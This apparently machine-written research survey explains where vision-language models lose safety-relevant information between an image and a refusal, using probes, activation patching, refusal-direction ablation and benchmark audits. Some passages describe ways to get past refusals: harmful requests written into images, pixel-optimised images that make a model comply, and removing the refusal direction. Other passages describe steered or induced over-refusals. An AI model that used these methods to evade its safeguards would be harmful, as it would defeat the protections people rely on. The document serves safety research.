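# Where multimodal models lose safety-relevant information between image and refusal

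## How a model turns a picture into an answer or a refusal

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and writes text in reply. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the models refuse more reliably when the request is in text than when it is in a picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may comply with a harmful request in an image even though its language component would refuse the same content in writing. Somewhere between the pixels and the first word of the reply, information needed for a refusal is lost or stops having an effect. Finding where this happens requires knowing the stages a picture passes through and having some idea of what a refusal looks like inside the network.

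### From pixels to the first word

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it has few parts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from the vision encoder CLIP, a small projector and the chat model Vicuna, which serves as the language backbone. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a pedestrian crossing with a red light and asks, "Can I cross now?"

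The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 rows of 24. The vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, starts with one vector per patch and revises them all through 24 layers. In each layer, every patch can draw on every other, so the vector for the patch with the red lamp can also carry information about the road around it. The output is a grid of 576 vectors. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) starts with the same number and studies how many of them a model can do without.

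The backbone cannot use these vectors directly because they come from a network with its own format. The projector, here a network of two layers, converts each one into a visual token, a vector that the backbone accepts in the place of a word. A visual token occupies a position in the input as a word would, but it need not match the vector of any actual word. In LLaVA-1.5 each patch yields one visual token, so the photograph takes up 576 positions and the question only a handful. Other models use different numbers of visual tokens. Among those that Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Gemma-3-12B represents an image with up to 256 and InternVL3-8B with up to 1,792.

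The visual tokens come before the question. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the input as a single sequence, which for LLaVA-1.5 is

$$I = [v_1, \dots, v_{576},\; t_1, \dots, t_{N}]$$

where each $v$ is a visual token and each $t$ a text token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The order has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Each position in such a backbone can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so the visual tokens pass through all the layers without any access to the question. The hidden state for the red lamp (the vector that the model holds for that position after a given layer) is the same whether the user asks about crossing or about the make of a parked car. Whatever the question needs from the picture, later positions have to fetch.

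The backbone has 32 layers in the version with 7 billion parameters and 40 in the version with 13 billion. Leaving out some details of scaling, layer $\ell$ updates the hidden state at position $i$ by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}$$

The attention term $a$ gathers information from other positions, while the feed-forward term $f$ works on one position alone, so the red lamp can influence the reply only through attention. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, using ordinary questions about pictures, and found that information flowed mainly from the image to the words of the question, and then from those words to the last position of the input.

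That last position is the final token. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the template, the fixed markers around the user's words, rather than the question. After the last layer, the model converts the token's hidden state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary and uses these to choose the first word of the answer. It then adds that word to the input and repeats the process to choose the next one. Refusals tend to open in a few stock ways, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores refusal from the probability of first words such as "Sorry" and "I". Much of the research on refusal therefore examines one vector, the hidden state at the final token just before the model writes anything.

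### Models that learn from pictures earlier

LLaVA-1.5's developers took an image encoder and a chat model that were already trained and taught them to work together in two rounds, the scheme that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes for the original LLaVA. The first round used 558,000 captioned pictures and changed only the projector. The second used 665,000 examples of instructions with replies and changed both the projector and the backbone.

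Many newer models are called "natively multimodal", but researchers define the term differently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) excludes the LLaVA arrangement, which it calls late fusion. It includes mid fusion, in which encoders feed a jointly trained multimodal backbone, and early fusion, in which text and pictures enter one shared space with no independent encoder. It classes Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as native, whereas Li and colleagues group both with the adapted models, which add a vision encoder to an existing language model. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-9B as trained with early fusion, although that model has a vision encoder. It is safer to ask separately whether a model has a distinct vision encoder and whether its backbone learned from pictures while it was still learning language.

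*Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) takes a pretrained encoder, trains it jointly with the backbone, and mixes pictures into the data from the start of pre-training. It replaces LLaVA's projector with a merger that combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, so a 24-by-24 grid would yield 144 tokens instead of 576. Two other recent models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also keep an encoder. Kimi K3's developers trained theirs from scratch.

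Many native models still use an encoder, a projector and a backbone in sequence, and the main change is how long the parts have trained together. Encoder-free models are the exception, because they feed projected patches straight into the backbone. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched families of both designs and concluded that, without an encoder, the early layers of the backbone do the encoding instead. Such models have no sharp boundary between encoding a picture and interpreting it.

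### Refusal and the refusal direction

A backbone has usually already learned to refuse some requests, because its developers fine-tuned it on written examples, some to answer and some to decline. The multimodal model inherits this behavior. The visual training that follows has other aims. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues list data for answering questions about pictures, reading text in pictures, locating objects and general conversation, but none meant to teach refusal. *FigStep* (2023), an early study of harmful requests written inside images, raised the suspicion that training had aligned the visual vectors with the language model in meaning but not in safety.

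Some developers add safety training with pictures, but it tends to come late and leave the vision encoder unchanged. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) used 3,000 safety examples, half harmful and half benign, to train small add-on weights in the backbone while keeping the vision encoder fixed. This was a research setup, and a large developer may well use far more data.

Inside a text model, refusal has a surprisingly simple handle. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

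$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the hidden state for instruction $x$ at layer $\ell$ and a fixed position after the instruction. Repeating the subtraction for every layer and every template position after the instruction gives many candidate vectors. The researchers tested these on separate instructions and kept the one that best induced refusal when added and prevented it when removed, with little other change in behaviour. This vector is the refusal direction. Adding it to the hidden states of Gemma 7B made the model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

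The result of the formula depends on which two groups of prompts are compared, and this choice matters for pictures. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two contrasts are almost the same for a text model that refuses nearly everything harmful. They differ more when a model answers many of the harmful inputs, as happens with images, because the first contrast groups an answered harmful request with the harmful prompts and the second groups it with the answered ones. Two papers may therefore both report a "refusal direction" but have measured somewhat different things.

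A later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction leads a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the instruction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), the harmfulness direction comes from the instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it, and a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harm remains.

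Models have more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one for each of 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that many were clearly different. Yet adding any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. They differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. A single direction therefore still works for raising refusals, but it doesn't capture everything that refusal consists of.

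### Harm in the picture and harm in the request

A picture can show harmful content, such as a weapon, an injury or a theft in progress, but whether anyone intends harm usually depends on the request. A user might send a photograph of a handgun and ask how to store it safely, or send a photograph of a quiet house and ask how to get in unnoticed. If a model declines a benign question because of a harmful picture, Li and colleagues score that as an error, called an over-refusal. Even if the encoder registers the handgun perfectly, the backbone must still combine that content with what the user wants.

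Researchers test models with inputs that differ in where the harmful content appears, and a result for one kind of input may not hold for another.

| Kind of input | Where the harm sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harm | In the text, whatever the image shows | "Write a note that will scare my neighbour into moving out", with a photograph of a garden |
| Implicit harm | In the image; the text is neutral | A photograph of a pickpocket at work, with a request to list the steps of the activity |
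| Typographic image | In words that the image contains | The sentence about the neighbour as writing in a picture, with a request to respond to it |
| Joint hazard | Only in the combination | A railing at a cliff edge, with "Can I stand beyond the railing?" |
| Image altered by optimisation | In the text or concealed in the image, whose pixels someone has computed to make the model comply | None given |

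When the harm is explicit in the text, the model does not need the picture to refuse, so any change in refusal comes from the picture's presence. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that even an empty image has an effect. When the harm is implicit, the model needs the picture to recognize it. Li and colleagues pair the same neutral sentence, a request for the steps of the activity shown, with harmful and harmless photographs, so a difference in refusal between the two groups can come only from the image. A typographic image contains the request itself, so it carries the intent as well as the content. The model has to recognize the words from their shapes before any training on written requests can apply.

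Joint hazards differ from the other cases because the user typically means no harm. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built pairs of inputs in which changing one word ("behind" the railing or "beyond" it) or editing one patch of the image turns a safe combination into an unsafe one. The right reply to the person at the cliff edge is a warning, and a refusal direction computed from malicious requests may be largely unrelated to it. Images altered by optimisation are a separate problem because they can look ordinary to a person while their changed pixels exploit the network's arithmetic. A model's failure on such an image is therefore weak evidence about how it handles unaltered photographs.

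### Erased, unreadable or ignored

The pedestrian crossing example also distinguishes three things people mean when they say that a model "loses" a hazard. A stage has *erased* the colour of the lamp if it outputs the same vectors for red and for green. No later stage can recover the colour from those vectors, though the backbone may still guess it from the surrounding text.

The colour is *kept but unreadable* if the vectors differ but the next stage cannot use the difference in the form it arrives in. This could happen wherever the encoder and backbone were trained separately. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a fixed encoder to a fixed language model through a single trained layer, and found that the visual tokens came to resemble the model's own language features only in its middle-to-late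 layers. An earlier layer that responds to a dangerous word might therefore not respond to a picture of the same danger.

In the remaining case, the colour is *read but not acted on*. The model answers "yes" to "Is the traffic light red?" and "yes" again to "Can I cross now?" Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues add a question like the first to each of their edited images, to distinguish a failure to see the hazard from a failure to judge it. A correct answer shows that the backbone can retrieve the colour when asked for it, but not that it did so when asked about crossing. For harmful requests, the equivalent is a hidden state that moves along the harmfulness direction but hardly at all along the refusal direction.

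All three look alike from outside because the model complies in each case. Telling them apart requires measurements on the hidden states, mainly probes, which test what a classifier can recover from them, and patching, which copies them from one run into another. The diagnosis also depends on which token position is measured. The information that the lamp is red may persist in the visual tokens up to the last layer but never reach the final token, which the model uses to predict its first word.

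## How to test whether a stage still carries safety information

Some tests read a model's hidden states without changing them. Others intervene by changing a hidden state or blocking a connection, then measure the effect on the answer. Reading the hidden states can show that a stage still carries the colour of a traffic light in the image, but showing that the answer depends on that colour requires an intervention.

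### Reading a hidden state

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, for example 500 photographs of a crossing with a red light and 500 with a green one. The researcher saves the hidden state at one layer and position of each run, then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from it. The model itself does not change. The classifier is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state $h$:

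$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network at once.

Researchers test the probe on inputs not used in training and often report its AUROC. This is the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe case higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only the ranking and doesn't determine the score above which a case should count as unsafe.

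A high AUROC shows that some weighted sum of this vector's entries separates the two labels in this dataset. A low AUROC could mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats whether information is present and whether a linear classifier can read it as separate questions. A failed linear probe is therefore not enough to show that a stage has erased information about a hazard. To support that claim, more flexible probes should also fail, and full proof would require the hazardous and harmless inputs to produce identical vectors.

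The logit lens needs no training data. It takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer, which gives every word a score called a logit. If "red" ranks near the top at layer 20, that layer already holds the colour in the format of the output vocabulary. A low rank doesn't rule the colour out, because the layer may hold it in another format. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict the safety verdict at least two layers before the logit lens could predict it equally well.

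### Why a later layer can be easier to probe

Information theory limits what a later stage can hold. Suppose that a property $Y$, such as the colour of the lamp, reaches stage $B$ only through stage $A$. The data processing inequality then states that

$$I(Y;B) \le I(Y;A)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If $A$ is the output of the vision encoder and $B$ the output of the projector, the projector can keep information about the lamp or lose it, but it cannot add any.

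Probes tend to do better in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block. Training explains only part of this effect. In a small network for handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The explanation is that a probe measures what a simple reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text hold the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

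$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the smallest average error a reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$, and the second is the smallest average error with $X$. Error is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the result is ordinary mutual information, which cannot rise from layer to layer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, the result can rise. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not a violation because processing creates no new information. The two statements are compatible because the inequality applies to mutual information, and only the usable part of that information rises.

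A linear probe can fail on a layer that contains all the information needed to identify harmful inputs. Suppose a layer outputs a vector with two entries, each 0 or 1, and the input is harmful exactly when the entries differ. Every weighted sum of the two entries then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the next layer computes the square of their difference, a linear probe on that layer classifies every input correctly, although the layer has added no information.

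The inequality still implies that if a probe recovers the colour of the lamp from a late stage, and the picture was the only source of that information, then every earlier stage on the path must have carried it. Changes in the probe's score from layer to layer are much weaker evidence of how much information each layer carries. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains that a linear probe's estimate can rise while the true information falls. A score may also fall because the information has changed format or moved to another position.

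The inequality also applies only to a complete path. The final token depends on the request as well as the image, so it can carry more information about harm than all the visual tokens together.

### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the crossing photograph with a green light and the same photograph with a red light, each paired with the question "Can I cross now?" The researcher runs the model on the green version and saves its hidden states. Then, while running the model on the red version, the researcher replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. If the answer moves towards "yes", the copied state carried information that the answer depends on.

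Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measure the size of the effect by normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}^{u} - P^{u}}{P^{s} - P^{u}}$$

$P^{s}$ is the probability of a "safe" verdict for the safe input, $P^{u}$ is that probability for the unsafe input, and $\tilde{P}^{u}$ is that probability for the unsafe input after patching. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, recovery is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A value of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it raised the probability to the safe input's level.

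Copying states in only one direction can mislead an experimenter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that one direction tests whether a state is sufficient for a behaviour and the other tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that two positions both carry the information that the light is red, and that either is enough to make the model answer "no". Copying one of them from the red run into the green run produces a "no", so the position looks decisive. Replacing the same position in the red run with its green version changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant, but only because the other position still carries the information.

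Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs. If the green light came from a photograph of another street, the patch would carry over the weather and the traffic too. Some researchers add random noise to the first input instead of using a second. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices can change the conclusions, and recommended replacing tokens with comparable ones. A patch in a late layer contains the results of all earlier layers, so high recovery at the final token shows that the information has reached that token, but not where the model computed it.

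The unit used to measure a patch's effect can also mislead. Let $z$ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Raising $z$ from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Yes" (relative to "No") from 27% to 73%, but the same increase from −6 to −4 adds less than two percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because equal contributions count equally on that scale. However, they warn that a patch can improve it just by damaging the model, since the damage makes a confident wrong answer less confident.

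Attention knockout tests a connection. The researcher chooses the positions that would send information, such as the visual tokens, and the positions that would receive it, such as the final token, and blocks attention between them in a few consecutive layers. With $\tilde z$ for the value of $z$ under the block, the remaining share of the difference between the safe and the unsafe verdict is

$$\frac{\tilde z^{s} - \tilde z^{u}}{z^{s} - z^{u}}$$

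A share near 0 means the difference depended on this connection in these layers. A share near 1 means the connection wasn't necessary, perhaps because a second route carried the same information.

Steering and directional ablation act on one direction in the space of hidden states, usually the difference between two averages, like the refusal direction. With $d$ for the direction and $\hat d$ for the same direction scaled to length one, the two operations are

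$$h' = h + c\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (\hat d^{\top} h)\,\hat d$$

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state and tests whether doing so is enough to change the answer. Directional ablation removes the hidden state's component along the direction and tests whether the answer depends on it. A large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model, so careful researchers repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. They also leave the tested example out of the averages that define the direction.

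### Decodable information that has no effect

A probe and a patch at the same place can give opposite results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, the type of network most of these models use as a vision encoder, to count black shapes on a grid. They then compared an image of two shapes with a copy that had one shape removed. In the middle layers, copying the hidden state of the shared shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count from such states only weakly. In the last layers, probes on the shapes' hidden states were more than 90% accurate, but patching those states no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention had stopped carrying the count from the shapes to the position that produces the answer. The same could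 happen to visual tokens in a language backbone.

In a language model, a probe can also rely on parts of a hidden state that matter little to the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many learned features, to find the features the probe weighted most. Some of these features also strongly influenced the model's output, and removing them flipped its true-or-false answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped the answer for 6% of statements, and removing random features flipped it for 1%.

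Even a perfect probe score does not show which layer of a model uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B's full hidden state scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, but interventions had by far their clearest effect at layer 5.

A similar gap appears between a model's risk scores and its ordinary answers. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) pairs each request with two photographs, one of a safe scene and one of a dangerous scene. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains while either above a rail yard or on the track. When instructed to label each case, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B assigned a higher probability of "UNSAFE" to the dangerous photograph in 92% and 93% of 150 pairs, respectively. Given only the request and the photograph,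 both models recommended shutter speeds to the photographer on the track. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each.

The instruction to assess safety, like the separate question about the colour of the traffic light, may have drawn out information that the ordinary request did not, so the models did not necessarily read the hazard and then fail to act on it. Probing or patching the run that produced the ordinary answer would test this more directly.

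### Why visual tokens cannot carry the user's intent

The token position a probe reads limits what it can find. As the crossing example showed, visual tokens can't access a request that comes after them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, checked this in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When they replaced the request without changing the input's length, the largest change in any visual token was exactly 0.0 at every layer they measured. When they put the request before the image, entries in the visual tokens in deep layers changed by up to 155.7.

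If a user uploads a photograph of spoiled food before typing a request, the visual tokens can hold the fact that the food is spoiled, but not whether the user wants to describe the dish or serve it. This is true in the encoder, in the projector and at the image positions throughout the backbone, although text that precedes the image, such as a system message, could influence the visual tokens inside the backbone. A failure to combine the hazard with the request must therefore arise at later positions, and the final token is the natural place to look.

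The final token can react to the request even when the request barely helps predict a benchmark's labels. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at the final token on two benchmarks, then swapped the requests without retraining, and between 6% and 32% of the probes' predictions flipped. They also trained new probes on runs without the real request. On images absent from training, these ranked the cases at least as well as the original probes in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the real request never added more than 0.017 to the AUROC.

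### Benchmarks that one modality can solve

Zhang and colleagues audited five public benchmarks that test whether a model can judge a picture and a request together. Before running any vision-language model, they trained a linear classifier on simple colour statistics of the images.

| Benchmark | Images | Image-request records | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,751 | 1,788 | 0.593 |
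| MSSBench | 578 | 1,200 | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench, type 2 | 76 | 76 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 1,558 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 1,452 | 1.000 |

In the last three, colour statistics alone are enough, or nearly enough, to predict the label. They are much less predictive in VSCBench and MSSBench, but probes on the average of the visual tokens, which have no access to the request, still reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on new images. In MSSBench, every photograph appears with several requests, always with the same label, so a probe can do well by detecting dangerous scenes without combining the image with the request.

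That is some evidence that the visual tokens carry the hazard, but the safe and dangerous photographs in MSSBench also come from different sources. Barrios and Barrios report that the safe ones come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the dangerous ones from the web. The rule "unsafe if the longer side exceeds 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of cases correctly, which ties or beats every commercial model they tested except Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the seven at 88.4%. The colour statistics presumably did not capture this cue because they do not include image size.

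A model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same square format, AUROC fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the two models that ranked the scenes best. Those two were not relying on image size, although the sources may still differ in photographic style.

The split between training and test data can create another shortcut. Splitting MSSBench by the wording of the request leaves 58.5% of its records sharing a photograph with a record on the other side. With that split, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues kept all uses of a photograph on the same side, the probe caught 29.9%.

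Pairing each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request prevents a probe from distinguishing the requests by the image alone. Zhang and colleagues collected 198 such pairs from MOSSBench, and a probe on the final token of Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.939. When they replaced every photograph with a uniform gray canvas, a probe on those runs reached 0.965, so the wording of the request was enough to distinguish them. The wording was still enough in the 133 pairs without any word from a list of 80 hazard terms, where the AUROC was 0.976. Barrios and Barrios found a similar weakness in HoliSafe, a benchmark in which both members of a pair share an image. With the image removed, the best of their 14 models still reached 0.914.

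### A control that needs both the scene and the request

Zhang and colleagues rearranged MSSBench into groups of four to block both shortcuts. In each group, a safe scene and a hazardous scene each appear once with a request to observe and once with a request to act.

| | Observe: "What is in this picture?" | Act: "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

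A probe succeeds on a group if it gives the highest of the four scores to the one unsafe case. A rule that uses only the image can score spoiled food above fresh food, but it must give the same score to both requests about the spoiled food. The unsafe case then ties with a safe one for first place, and a random choice between them is right half the time. A rule that uses only the request has the same problem with the two cases in the right-hand column. Neither rule can have an expected success rate above 0.5, and random scores would succeed in a quarter of the groups.

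An ordinary AUROC over all the cases would hide this limit. The image rule ranks the unsafe case above the two safe cases with fresh food and ties it with the third safe case, and a tie counts as half. Its AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 3, or 0.833, even though it ignores the request.

The researchers built 600 groups and trained probes on the final token's hidden state about a third of the way through each backbone. For comparison, they ran the image and the request separately and concatenated the two hidden states. A probe on the concatenated vector has information about both inputs, but the model has not processed them together.

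| Input to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Run with the request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| The two separate states, joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Run with image and request together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The scores of 0.958 and 0.930 are good evidence that the final token carries information about both the scene and the intended action, but weak evidence that the model has identified the danger of the combination, because the joined vector does almost as well. A linear probe can pick out the unsafe case from the joined vector by simple addition. If it adds one point for spoiled food and one for a request to act, the unsafe case gets two points and the others get one or none, so the unsafe case scores highest in every group.

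A harder control would pair two requests with two scenes so that the first request is unsafe only in the first scene and the second only in the second. Adding a scene score to a request score could not rank all four cases correctly, because the first request would have to score both higher and lower than the second. If a linear probe succeeded on such groups, it would show that the model had combined the two inputs.

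In the last layer before the answer, which sets the first word, the scores for the full run fell to 0.831 and 0.556, below the 0.859 and 0.803 of the joined states. Much of what was easy to read in the middle of the backbone had become harder to read there. The probe scores don't show whether the model discarded the information or changed its form, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers. They also drew all the requests to observe from a bank of eight sentences, so a probe may have learned those sentences instead of the general difference between looking and acting.

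### Probes on a new benchmark

In addition to the probes for the groups of four, the researchers trained separate probes on VSCBench and tested them on MSSBench, and vice versa. The AUROC of these probes fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for probes trained and tested on different images from the same benchmark.

The threshold was part of the problem. When set for 5% false alarms on MSSBench, it produced as many as 79.5% on VSCBench. Resetting it with harmless examples from VSCBench brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught on average only 6% to 14% of the unsafe cases, because their ranking of cases was close to random and a new threshold cannot fix that. Zhang and colleagues do not determine the cause. The probes may have learned cues specific to one set of photographs, or the models may represent the hazards in the two benchmarks differently.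 In either case, a high AUROC on one benchmark does not establish that a model has a general representation of danger.

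## What the vision encoder records about harmful images

The vision encoder has no access to the user's request, so the only question at this stage is whether its output differs when a picture shows something harmful, such as a handgun on a table. The training of CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, suggests that its output should differ. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. Training made each image's vector similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) points out that these data include unsafe material. A picture of a street fight is easier to match to its caption if the image vector records the fight.

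### Classifiers trained on CLIP features

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to measure what vision encoders record about harmful images. They collected images from LAION-5B, a dataset drawn from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the images using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy, which gave 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe images. The team trained one probe per category on 80% of the images and tested the probes on the rest.

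The probes reached an F1 score of 0.859. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Flagging every image would score only about 0.57 on this mix, so CLIP's features contain much of what the annotators considered harmful. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the remaining error may come from the labels.

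Qu and colleagues also tested the probes on images from other sources. For comparison, they trained a second kind of CLIP-based classifier, which learns prompts for "safe" and "unsafe" and gives each image the label of the more similar prompt.

| Test images | F1, linear probes | F1, learned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 0.859 | 0.687 |
| Nudity (NudeNet) | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 |
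| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 |
| AI-generated images (MultiHeaded) | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| Morally charged scenes (SMID) | 0.365 | 0.623 |

A low score on new images, such as the 0.365 here, is weak evidence that the encoder has lost the harmful content, because the learned prompts score much higher on the same images with the same encoder. Some of the difference may come from the threshold, since F1 depends on how readily a classifier flags an image, but that would not be a failure of the encoder either.

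Classifiers also fail on paintings and grids of small images. Qu and colleagues took realistic sexual and violent photographs that existing classifiers had labelled correctly, redrew them in an oil-painting style of increasing strength, and rearranged them into grids. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids finer. The three classifiers in this test, two of them built on CLIP, had been trained only on real-world images. The probes that scored 0.859 were trained partly on AI-generated art and correctly classified most images of both kinds. The older classifiers therefore probably failed because of what they had learned, although the experiment with paintings did not include the new probes.

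These results are indirect evidence about what a language backbone receives, because classifiers of this kind normally use CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's projector receives the grid of patch vectors.

### Harms that a picture can and cannot show

Some harms are much easier to detect than others. Qu and colleagues report F1 by category for several existing classifiers, including Q16, which uses learned prompts on CLIP, and MultiHeaded, which uses linear probes on CLIP. GPT-4V, a general multimodal model from OpenAI, is included for comparison. A dash means the classifier does not cover the category.

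| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.757 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.839 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.738 |
| Deception | 0.652 | – | 0.673 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | 0.780 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | 0.590 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | 0.681 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.423 |

Nudity and gore usually fill a large part of a picture and look much the same from one picture to the next. A hateful symbol may cover only a few patches, and its meaning depends on history. Q16 and GPT-4V both classified 58 hateful images as safe, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic caricature. Missed symbols explain only part of the low scores, because GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones.

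Which categories are easiest to detect also depends on the classifier and the images. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma 2, an image moderation model, on AI-generated images that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful together with their prompts. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the images safe. It detected violent images most easily and sexually explicit ones least easily, whereas sexual images are among the easiest to detect in UnsafeBench. A classifier can also miss harmful images because it doesn't cover their category. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images. That checker uses CLIP, but Qu and colleagues list it as covering only sexual content, so it would miss a violent image even if CLIP recorded the violence.

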